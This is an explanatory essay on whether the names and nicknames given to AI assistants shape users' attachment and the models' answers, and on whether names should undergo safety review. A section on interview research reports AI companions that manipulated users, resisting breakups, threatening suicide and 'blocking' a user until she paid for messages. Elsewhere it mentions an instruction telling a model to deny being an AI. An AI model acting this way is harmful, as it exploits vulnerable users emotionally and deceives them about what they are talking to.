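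None of the 11 questions about ChatGPT in that survey were about nicknames, and the only one about dependency was about relying on it for tasks. But the researchers also collected 105 usable chat histories. Searching such histories could show whether anxious users name their assistants more often, and when they start.

### Three explanations for the same survey

Suppose a survey found that people who nickname an assistant are twice as likely to depend on it. The nickname might have deepened the attachment, or the attachment might have led to the nickname. Loneliness might also make people more likely both to nickname an assistant and to depend on it.

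The third explanation can produce a large difference even if nicknames have no effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely. Among the lonely users, 60% choose a nickname and 30% become dependent. Among the others, 20% choose a nickname and 5% become dependent. Within each group, users are equally likely to become dependent whether or not they chose a nickname.

| | Users | Dependent users | Share dependent |
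|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a nickname | 280 | 44 | 15.7% |
| Chose no nickname | 720 | 56 | 7.8% |

A company that saw these figures might remove the name field from its app without changing how many users become dependent. Comparing lonely users only with other lonely users would reveal the mistake, but real surveys can't measure everything that might lead people both to name an assistant and to depend on it.

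### A stress ball, a stapler and a mug

Consumer researchers have avoided this problem by choosing at random who names a product. Stoner, Loken and Stadler Blank (2018), in *The Name Game*, proposed that naming a thing creates psychological ownership, the feeling that it is "mine" regardless of who legally owns it. They quote a writer on names who called naming a possession "both a sign of growing affection and a spur to further bonding". Their experiments test whether naming does lead to further bonding.

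In the first, they gave 48 students a plain yellow stress ball and asked a randomly chosen group to name it and explain the name. Four weeks later, 40 students returned and said how much money they would want for the ball. Those who had named it asked for $4.07 on average, compared with $2.67 for the others.

In the second experiment, 200 students saw pictures of a blue stapler. Some chose a name for it, some read that its name was "Blue" or "Steve", and some saw no name. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they felt they owned the stapler and how likely they were to buy it.

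| Stapler's name | Feeling of ownership | Intention to buy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79 | 3.50 |
| "Steve", assigned | 1.95 | 3.74 |
| "Blue", assigned | 1.98 | 3.75 |
| Chosen by the participant | 2.80 | 4.49 |

Only the self-chosen names made a significant difference. This is a reason not to apply the experiments on Emma, Sam and Alex directly to nicknames, because the researchers chose those names. A person might feel nothing about an assistant called Sam but still grow attached to one she named herself.

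A third experiment, with 121 people online, suggested why. Participants rated a stapler or a mug under three names, one of which they had made up, and felt more ownership of the object when they thought its name was creative and suited it. But they knew which name was theirs and may have preferred it for that reason.

The effect on ownership is also smaller than it sounds. The average of 2.80 is well below the middle of the scale, so most students who named the stapler presumably still didn't feel it was theirs. The students who didn't name it had no comparable creative task, and choosing a colour for the stapler or writing a sentence about it might have increased ownership just as much.

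Stoner and colleagues did not test AI assistants and left names such as Siri and Alexa to later research. A nickname could matter more for an assistant than for a stapler, because an assistant can use the name in its replies and remember the day the user chose it. But an assistant gives people far more to judge it by than a picture of a stapler does, so the name might matter less.

Naming might also give people a feeling of control, which is different from affection. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Pitfalls of Nickname Branding* describes an experiment in which more than 130,000 consumers saw advertisements for UPS or Target. The click-through rate was 42% lower when the advertisements used the nicknames "Big Brown" and "Tarzhay" instead of the formal names. The researchers' explanation is that giving a name conveys control, so a brand that adopts its nickname appears to defer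 to its customers. If the same holds for assistants, naming a dot Puck could make its owner less wary of it without making him any more attached.

### How to test a nickname

A good experiment would begin with people who had used an unnamed assistant for a week, so researchers could measure loneliness and dependence before anyone chose a name. They would then invite a random half to choose a nickname and measure dependence every week for a month or more. A third group could receive a nickname chosen by someone else, and a fourth could choose a colour for the assistant's icon, to check whether any personal choice has the same effect.

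Some people would decline the invitation, and some in the uninvited group would invent a nickname anyway. The researchers should therefore compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second end up using a nickname, and average dependence differs by 0.05 points, the effect on those who chose a nickname because of the invitation is

0.05 / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.10 points

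This assumes that the invitation affects dependence only by leading people to choose a name. An effect of 0.10 would be about as large as the difference that Fang and colleagues found between an engaging voice and text. Detecting it would take a lot of people. The standard deviation of dependence in their trial was 0.73, so with the usual 5% and 80% standards each group would need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.73² / 0.05² ≈ 3,300

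people. Adjusting for each person's earlier score would reduce the number considerably, because earlier dependence predicts later dependence well.

Testing whether fondness leads people to name an assistant requires a separate experiment. Researchers could give some people a warmer assistant than others, ask nobody to name it, and count how many in each group do. More nicknames for the warmer version would be evidence that it does. Both experiments could find an effect, in which case naming and attachment would reinforce each other.

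### What the studies of emotional use measured

In the largest of these studies, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and MIT used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most conversations contained little emotional content. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, a small minority had emotional content, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in more than half of their conversations.

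The "Pet Name" classifier detected the assistant calling the user something like "honey", not the user naming the assistant. The main analysis had no classifier for nicknames in users' messages. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations in which it used pet names, but the model may have encouraged the friendship or may only have been responding to it.

Phang and colleagues also compared heavy users who had written custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to respond, with those who had not. The classifier results did not differ meaningfully between them. Some users presumably put a nickname in these instructions, but many others would have asked only for shorter answers, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of nicknames.

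In the joint trial, which Fang and colleagues describe in detail, 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They did not vary the assistant's name. The two available voices were named Ember and Sol, but one sounded male and the other female, so a difference in results between them would be weak evidence that the names had an effect.

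People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month. Each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this result has the same three possible explanations as a link between nicknames and dependence.

The randomized comparisons are more informative, and their results went against a common expectation. At the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than people who typed, and those with the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. Fang and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that text may let users imagine whatever voice and personality they like best. If so, a nickname that users choose could matter more than a human feature the company adds.

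Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions and had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot called Study Bot. From the third week, participants began to see Study Bot more as they saw their own companions. They mention names as one of the traits people attribute to a companion, but they don't list naming among the constructs they study.

The result still bears on nicknames because Study Bot is not an endearing name. It suggests that people bring much of the relationship with them and don't need a lovable name to begin another. However, everyone in the study already had a companion, so newcomers might respond differently. It is also unknown whether the convergence would have been faster if the bot had a more endearing name.

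AI companions can also create attachment through what they write. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) reports on interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of the participants also shared parts of their chats. Some used dedicated companion apps, and others used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

The companions asked for reassurance, ended most replies with another question and resisted when users tried to leave. One threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. Another would "block" its user after an argument, and she used up her free messages trying to reconcile, so she had to pay for more. A third participant recalled telling her Replika that she feared dying alone. It replied that she would meet many people and "you have me". She said that from then on it seemed less like a tool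 and more like a person.

Chen and Hiniker don't report measuring naming. Their interviews can't show how common such behaviour is, because they recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships online. But the interviews do show why a survey of nicknames could mislead. A companion that begs its user to stay may be more likely both to get a nickname and to cause dependence, and removing the nickname wouldn't stop the begging.

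Only one of these studies, on companionship behaviour, recorded naming directly. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) selected 53 detailed posts about AI companionship from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit and sorted what users described into categories. One category covered users who gave the assistant a name or received one from it. They regard naming, like calling the assistant a friend, as a sign of an escalating relationship.

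The benchmark tests four models with 368 messages based on the categories, 12 of them about naming. Gemma-3 welcomed the idea of a name, replying that it "makes our conversations feel more personal". Such a reply might encourage a user to become more attached, but the benchmark doesn't test this. It also doesn't compare the same conversation with and without a nickname.

### When the companion changes but the name stays

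*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts by Character.AI users. About a fifth of all the posts described emotional attachment, and some users wrote of intense grief when a chatbot became inaccessible. Those users lost the chatbot's name, its manner and their shared history all at once, so their grief doesn't show which of these mattered to them.

An update to Replika in February 2023 partly separated a companion's name from its behaviour. The company removed erotic role-play from the app. Companions kept their names and faces, and users could still read their old conversations, but the companions now deflected advances they had previously welcomed. Many users wrote that their partner had been replaced by a stranger. The company later let people who had joined before the change return to the earlier version.

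Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They use the term "identity discontinuity" for users' sense that the companion was no longer the same one after the update. Users who felt this more strongly mourned more and valued the "new" companion less than the original, and experiments supported the same explanation. In further studies, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than other products.

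Keeping the name was therefore not enough to preserve the companion's identity. The update also removed a feature that people valued and some had paid for, so part of the reaction may have been anger at the company. But anger alone wouldn't explain why the sense that the companion's identity had changed predicted mourning.

GPT-4o is a similar case in a general assistant. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after users protested that the new model was colder. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. ChatGPT kept its name throughout, and any nickname a user had saved could carry over to the next model.

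| Change | Name the user sees or uses | Manner | Shared history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's 2023 update | Same | Different | Mostly kept |
| GPT-4o replaced in ChatGPT | Same, except for the model name | Different | Mostly kept |
| Character.AI chatbot becomes inaccessible | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Assistant renamed, nothing else changed | Different | Same | Kept |

In the first two rows, users most plausibly lost the assistant's manner. They may also have lost part of their shared history, since an old joke is harder to share with a model that responds to it differently. Only the last row would isolate the name, and neither Replika nor GPT-4o is an example of it. Phang and colleagues asked users whether they would be upset if ChatGPT's voice or "personality" changed significantly, or if they lost access to it, but not whether they would mind a new name.

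In the GPT-4o protests, users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, so a technical label became the name of something they missed. This suggests that people can become attached to an assistant without a human name. It also suggests that a label can gain emotional meaning from people's experiences with the assistant, so removing the label later might hurt them even though it had no effect at the start.

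An unchanged name could even make a change of manner worse. If Puck suddenly turns cold, the name implies that it is still the same Puck. A new name might make it easier to accept the replacement as someone else. On the other hand, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, describes users who imagine their companions choosing between the system's limits and feelings of their own. Such a user may see a colder Puck as the old one under restraint and find the familiar name comforting.

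Researchers could test these possibilities by changing only the assistant's name for one group of users, only its manner for a second and only its stored memory for a third, then asking each group whether it was still the same assistant. If participants are already dependent on the assistant, the experiment could cause the grief it is meant to study. Imagined scenarios, or assistants that volunteers have used for only a week or two, would be safer but would probably produce weaker reactions.

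### Does a nickname change the model too?

A nickname in the conversation or in stored memory could affect the model's answers as well as the user. Several models accepted the name Aria, but that does not show that a nickname makes them refuse less, flatter more or act more possessively.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion acted jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend, and that its replies became slightly more positive after she started calling him "my boy best friend". But that label described a person, so it gave the model information about a possible rival. The name "Puck" gives the model much less information, apart from the sprite's reputation for mischief.

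Real conversations alone can't show whether a nickname changes a model's behaviour, because people who use one may also confide more, and emotional conversations can change the behaviour by themselves. A researcher could take existing conversations in which users call the assistant Puck, replace the name with "ChatGPT" throughout, and have the same model answer the last message of each version several times. Any consistent difference in warmth, honesty or refusals would come from the nickname. Kaffee and colleagues' test messages could be used in the same way if each came in two versions.

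To test whether the model's reaction to a nickname adds to the user's attachment, the software could show each user's chosen nickname, such as "Puck", at the top of the window but remove it from the model's input for a random half of users. The two groups would then differ only in whether the model received the nickname. The comparison would fail if users in the group without it asked the assistant its name, because the answer could reveal that the model didn't have the nickname.

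## Should naming decisions go through safety review?

Before a company renames an assistant, its lawyers normally check whether someone else already owns the new name. The argument for adding a safety check has four premises:

1. A name can change what an assistant does or how people use it.
2. Some of those changes cause harm.
3. The tests that companies already run miss them.
4. A review would catch enough of them to justify its cost.

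The argument needs all four. Someone who thinks that names have large effects could still oppose a review that can't detect them.

### Small effects and larger causes

Names do affect both models and users. GPT-4o associated pleasant words with whichever product its prompt said it was, and people in an investment experiment trusted a robo-advisor more when it was named Alex. An opponent of review can accept both results and point out that neither involved a dangerous request or real money. When researchers came closer to testing whether a name alone changes refusals or self-disclosure, they found almost no effect. Qwen refused about as often with its identity line as without it, and people were no more willing to confide in an assistant called Sam than in one called Assistant No.1.

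Those experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect. That possibility alone doesn't justify a safety review, since an app's typeface might have a modest effect too and nobody proposes reviewing typefaces. There is more reason to check a name, because it can enter the model's input and because some names have had large effects on some behaviour, as Claude's name did on GLM's answers about censored subjects. That justifies a quick check of the model's answers, but not an extensive one.

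Another objection is that the review has the wrong target. The instruction "Never say you are AI" sharply reduced AI disclosure, and no experiment has found that a name alone does the same. A company with one week for testing should spend it on instructions like that one. But companies often choose a name and a character together, and the name can influence the character. A writer is more likely to invent a childhood for an assistant called Emma than for one called Account Assistant. It makes more sense to review the name, character and instructions together, and treat the name as one of the parts that a tester can vary.

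To warrant safety review, a change also has to hurt someone. Most users would count GLM's greater openness as an improvement, and extra trust in an adviser is welcome when the adviser is good. A reviewer therefore needs to say who would be worse off and how. Examples of harm from AI assistants' names are still mostly hypothetical, but there are real examples of harm from names in medicine and driving, where people have had longer to collect them.

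### Drugs with similar names

A patient who needed the heart drug diltiazem once took digoxin instead because companies in two countries sold the two drugs under the same name, Dilacor. The case appears in *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote for drug companies. FDA pharmacists explain in *Drug Name Review* that the agency examines the name of every drug before it reaches the market. For prescription drugs, the name review is part of the review of the whole application.

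Much of the FDA's review relies on software that scores how closely a proposed drug name looks and sounds like existing ones. The FDA treats a pair as highly similar at 70% or more. It checks pairs between 55% and 69% for further warning signs, such as the same first letter, a shared run of at least three letters, and similar doses. FDA staff also test the name in simulated prescriptions. An error in a small simulation suggests a problem, but the agency warns that a lack of errors is only weak evidence that the name is safe. Showing that a name causes fewer than one error per thousand prescriptions would take a sample of about 26,000, even if the true rate were one in 2,000. The FDA accepts that no company will realistically run a study that large.

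The agency also looks for names that mislead. A drug that only relieves the symptoms of a chronic disease shouldn't have a name that sounds like "cure". The FDA describes an experiment that companies can use to test for this, and it would suit AI assistants well. Participants first answer questions about an invented neutral name that makes no claims. Half of them then see the proposed name, followed by an "extreme" name that is meant to mislead, and the other half see those two in reverse order. Higher safety ratings for the proposed name than for the neutral one suggest that the name implies that the product is safe. The extreme name shows whether participants can spot a misleading name at all, which makes it easier to trust a finding of no difference between the proposed and neutral names.

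A weakness of the design is that everyone sees the neutral name first. If people become more generous as they go along, the proposed name would look more persuasive than it is. Showing each name to a separate, randomly assigned group would avoid this.

Drug names are only partly comparable to the names of AI assistants. The FDA's methods would cover only the effects a name has through users, because renaming a pill doesn't change its chemistry, but a new identity line can also change a model's answers. The typical harm differs too, since a pharmacist who misreads a name may hand over the wrong pill, while few people open Claude when they meant to open ChatGPT, and those who do rarely come to harm.

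The FDA's guidance on reusing drug names fits AI assistants better. It advises against putting an established brand name on a product with a different active ingredient, because health professionals may assume they already know what the product contains. It also discourages companies from reusing the name of a discontinued drug. AI companies often do something similar. ChatGPT, for example, has kept its name through repeated changes of model. A drug's label lists the active ingredient as well as the brand, and an assistant could similarly display its model name and version. This would probably help users more than banning names like "Emma".

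The FDA once rejected more than half of the drug names it evaluated, according to RPM Report's *FDA Rejecting Fewer Proprietary Names*, but it accepted 74% between October 2013 and August 2014. *Navigating the processes and pitfalls of drug naming*, from the law firm Cooley, advises submitting names early and preparing backups. That is manageable for a drug that takes years to develop, but it would be a much heavier burden on a business that can set up a chatbot in a week.

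### Autopilot

Driver-assistance systems are a closer comparison because their names may affect how much people rely on a machine. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, describes a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. The survey covered the names of five systems that could steer and control speed but still needed the driver's attention. Each driver answered questions about two randomly assigned names.

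*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports what drivers thought of five systems after hearing only their names, with no brands or descriptions. For Tesla's Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). Six percent thought they could take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

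About 800 drivers judged each name, so chance can't explain a 15-point gap. The survey comes close to testing the name alone, although many drivers must have recognized Autopilot as Tesla's and may have been responding to the company's reputation. Tesla objected that the survey didn't represent Tesla owners or people with experience of the system, as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla’s Autopilot feature were found to be especially common*.

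Another survey, of people who owned such cars, suggests the objection has some merit. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, Autopilot and Super Cruise users were both more likely than ProPILOT users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that an activity they considered unsafe became safe once the system was on. Yet the name "Super Cruise" had not stood out to drivers who heard only the names. Super Cruise watches the driver's eyes with a camera and doesn't warn people who let go of the wheel, so its users' confidence may have come from its design rather than its name. If assistants are similar, a test of first impressions will reveal little about people who have used one for six months.

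California took legal action against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". From May 2021, Tesla's marketing used both names, along with a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations in November 2023. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department adopted a judge's conclusion in December 2025 that Tesla's use of both terms was misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" before any suspension of its dealer licence.

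Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided a 30-day sales suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed its other product's name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Safety may not have been the only motive. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla also discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada, which pushed owners towards a system that costs $99 a month.

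Nearly five years passed between the advertisements and the correction, which is a good reason to review such names before launch. But a judge could check "Autopilot" against the car because the name describes what a car can do. The precedent therefore applies to an assistant with a name like Dr Ava or Money Expert, but hardly at all to one called Rosie or Puck, since those names don't describe anything.

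### What companies already test

The third premise is that existing tests miss the effects of names. A developer could reply that it tests its assistant with the real system prompt, which contains the name. If so, testing the model's answers separately under the same name would add little.

The Jais team compared its whole deployed prompt with no prompt and, unusually, published the result. The best-known safety frameworks focus on models' capabilities rather than their names. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracks whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or improve AI systems themselves. Such a framework can reasonably ignore names, because renaming a model presumably doesn't change whether it can design a pathogen. A new name might still change the model's willingness to help, but there is little public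 evidence that any large developer tests this with only the name changed.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, customization and personalization in the company's own consumer products should never override any principle above "guideline", the lowest of the spec's five levels of authority. A dot nicknamed Puck may therefore joke more than one nicknamed Harbor, but it shouldn't become more willing to help with a weapon. This rule is an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Checking whether the rule holds would require tests with many nicknames.

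The developer's reply also doesn't cover assistants that other companies build. OpenAI can't test "You are Emma, who has worked in banking for ten years" before a bank has written it. Unless the bank runs its own tests, nobody checks that version. No test of a model can show whether customers tell Emma more than they told Harbor.

### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

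The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how officials read the law. Under them, the word "assistant" is too vague to count as disclosure by itself, so "Emma, your assistant" would not be enough, while "Emma, an AI assistant" has a much better chance of qualifying. Giving a chatbot a human profile picture makes it harder for the provider to argue that it is obviously an AI. The Commission doesn't mention human names here, but the picture is only an example, and a court could reasonably treat a name the same way.

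The European Commission also expects systems to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks, so the instruction "Never say you are AI" would conflict with its expectations. Systems that talk with children or act as companions will likely need to repeat the disclosure periodically. Agents should disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If Voorhees's dot emailed a restaurant to book a table, signing the message "Puck" would not be enough.

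Names matter directly in one part of the AI Act. A company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service "under their own name or trademark" is its provider and has the provider's duties. A bank that commissions Emma and brands it as its own may therefore take on duties it expected its supplier to have. EU consumer law, which applies alongside the Act, also forbids misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. It could apply to "Dr Ava" much as California law applied to "Autopilot".

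California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, neither bans human names for chatbots nor requires anyone to review them. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but not bots that only handle customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly state that it is artificial. A human name might help to prove that such a mistake is likely. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, during continuing conversations, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

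China's rules apply to public services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication in sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). They took effect on 15 July 2026 and make providers liable for violations (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). They forbid content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional responses (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). Coverage depends on what a service does, so the rules could cover a companion named Unit 7 but do not cover a weather app named Lily.

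Separate Chinese rules from March 2026 come closer to requiring a review before launch. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the rules require ethics reviews of AI activities that may pose ethical risks, and expert review of certain high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The experts could consider a companion's name as part of its design, but changing the name alone is unlikely to trigger such a review. The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) want regulators to add an advance risk assessment for humanlike services (*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*).

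These laws regulate what providers disclose and how humanlike services behave. None of them requires a safety review of the name itself.

### False alarms, nicknames and lost records

The fourth premise is about the drawbacks of review, one of which is that it rejects some harmless names. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 proposed names would cause real harm, and that a review flags 80% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 16 harmful names and miss four, but it would also flag 49 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged names would be harmless.

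Whether the 49 mistakes are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If someone just runs another test or picks another name, the mistakes do little harm. If a flag means a three-month delay, small companies will suffer most, and some will avoid the review by giving every product a bland name and putting the personality somewhere else.

Users such as Voorhees should be free to nickname their assistants without a regulator's permission. The EU's approach respects this by exempting people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of a company that deploys it. A review can instead cover what the company controls, such as the names it suggests, the tone of its invitation to choose one, and whether the software passes the nickname to the model. The company could test a few hundred nicknames in advance, including ones with a reputation, such as Sydney. If they turned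 out to affect refusals, it could show the nickname on screen but keep it out of the system prompt, though the nickname would still reach the model if the user typed it in a message.

Companies have their own reason to resist safety review, since a stable brand makes them accountable. If an assistant called Harbor gives dangerous advice about medication in March and the company renames it Rosie in April, a parent who searches for Rosie won't find reports of that advice. Journalists and regulators also use product names to connect complaints from different places. A review that led companies to change names after every bad test result could hide part of that record.

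This is a good argument against careless renaming, but not against review. A reviewer can ask whether the old name should remain visible and whether reports about Harbor will still reach people who use Rosie. A familiar name can also mislead users when the model behind it has changed. The company can address both problems by publishing a history of the assistant's names and models.

### Three ways to handle a new name

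| | No safety review | Standard safety tests on the exact deployed configuration | Separate name review with user studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Checks the trademark and watches for complaints | Repeats its tests of refusals and honesty with the final prompt, memory and filters | Compares how people react to the old, new and neutral names |
| What it can find | Problems that users notice and report | Changes in the model's answers, whatever caused them | Changes in trust, reliance, self-disclosure and attachment |
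| What it can miss | Slow or invisible harm | Changes in how people use the assistant | Rare harm, and effects that take months to appear |
| Likely time | None | Hours or days | Weeks or months |

Skipping safety review is reasonable when the new name is ordinary, the change appears only on screen, and the assistant's task is unimportant. For example, a product that converts recipes from cups to grams can be renamed Rosie without review.

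Repeating the standard tests is the best default whenever the new name enters the model's input. The company needs the tests anyway, and a few thousand requests cost little compared with a launch. It also doesn't have to settle first whether names themselves affect behaviour. If the assistant called Rosie gives worse answers than the one called Harbor, the company has a problem to fix, whether the cause is the name or a sentence in the prompt describing Rosie as mischievous. Swapping only the names back can then show which it is.

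A small test can miss a large decline in safety, so the company should decide in advance how large a decline it would tolerate, and launch only if the results rule out anything larger.

User studies cost more, so they need a specific reason. They are justified when the name implies an ability, as "Autopilot" did, or when the assistant offers companionship, serves children, or requests access to someone's bank account. In those cases, a change in users' behaviour could do harm even if every answer stayed the same.

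Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue against universal rules on humanlike design because the results of a study in one place may not hold in another.

### From Study Helper to Maya

A hypothetical company makes a homework assistant, Study Helper, for pupils aged 13 to 17. The marketing team wants to rename the assistant Maya, both on screen and in the identity line. The model, instructions and design will stay the same. The numbers below are invented.

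The old name, "Study Helper", also describes the assistant's job. That could lead the model to treat a message about an argument at home as outside its job and suggest a trusted adult. Changing the name to "Maya" removes that hint, so any change in the answers might come from losing the job description rather than from adding a human name.

The company writes 500 messages like those worried teenagers might send, about bullying, dieting, drugs and self-harm. It sends each message once with each of three identity lines and counts how often the model directs the pupil to an adult or a helpline.

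| Identity line | Share of answers that point to help |
|---|---|
| "You are Study Helper" | 82% |
| "You are Maya" | 72% |
| "You are Maya, a study helper" | 81% |

Here the human name caused almost none of the loss, and restoring three ordinary words recovered nearly all of it. A company that compared only the first two lines would have blamed "Maya" and looked for a different name, perhaps with the same result. The last difference, between 82% and 81%, has a margin of error of about five points, so the company would need several thousand messages to rule out a small decline.

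The tester should also try ordinary homework questions, in case the new line makes the model refuse chemistry questions. They should ask whether Maya is a real person, both directly and indirectly, for example by asking which school Maya went to.

The company then tests the name pupils see on screen. With permission from parents and pupils, it randomly assigns volunteers to see "Study Helper", "Maya" or a neutral invented name, "Velt", for several weeks. The identity line is the same for everyone and contains no name, so the model treats the groups alike. The company records how many conversations turn to personal matters, how often pupils check answers elsewhere, and whether they understand that the assistant is an AI. A separate group could rate an extreme name, such as "Your Best Friend", on paper to check that the questions can detect a misleading name.

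Research on adults can't replace this study. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that ratings of how humanlike the chatbot seemed rose with age until roughly the late forties and then fell. If that pattern extended to teenagers, they would find Maya less humanlike than their parents do. But the conversations covered harmless subjects and the curve was fitted mainly to adults, so nobody should use its youngest end to make a decision about lonely 14-year-olds.

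Suppose the name on screen raises the share of personal conversations from 2% to 3%. In a million conversations a month, the number of personal ones would rise from 20,000 to 30,000. If the model fails to direct users to help in about one in five of these, failures would rise from 4,000 to 6,000 a month, even though the model is no worse and the standard safety tests would show no change.

More openness may do some good. Some of the extra 10,000 conversations may come from pupils who would otherwise have told nobody about being bullied, and Maya may refer most of these pupils to someone who can help. The company could keep the name and improve the answers first. If it can't improve them, it has a good reason to stay with Study Helper.

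Either name needs a clear label saying that the product is an AI. A pupil can't tell from "Study Helper", any more than from "assistant", whether a person is typing, so in the EU the company should word the label so that a 13-year-old will understand it, and should probably add reminders. In California, a tool that only explains algebra may fall outside SB 243. If the marketing team later has Maya remember birthdays and ask how the weekend went, the law could well apply, and the company should repeat both tests before releasing those features.
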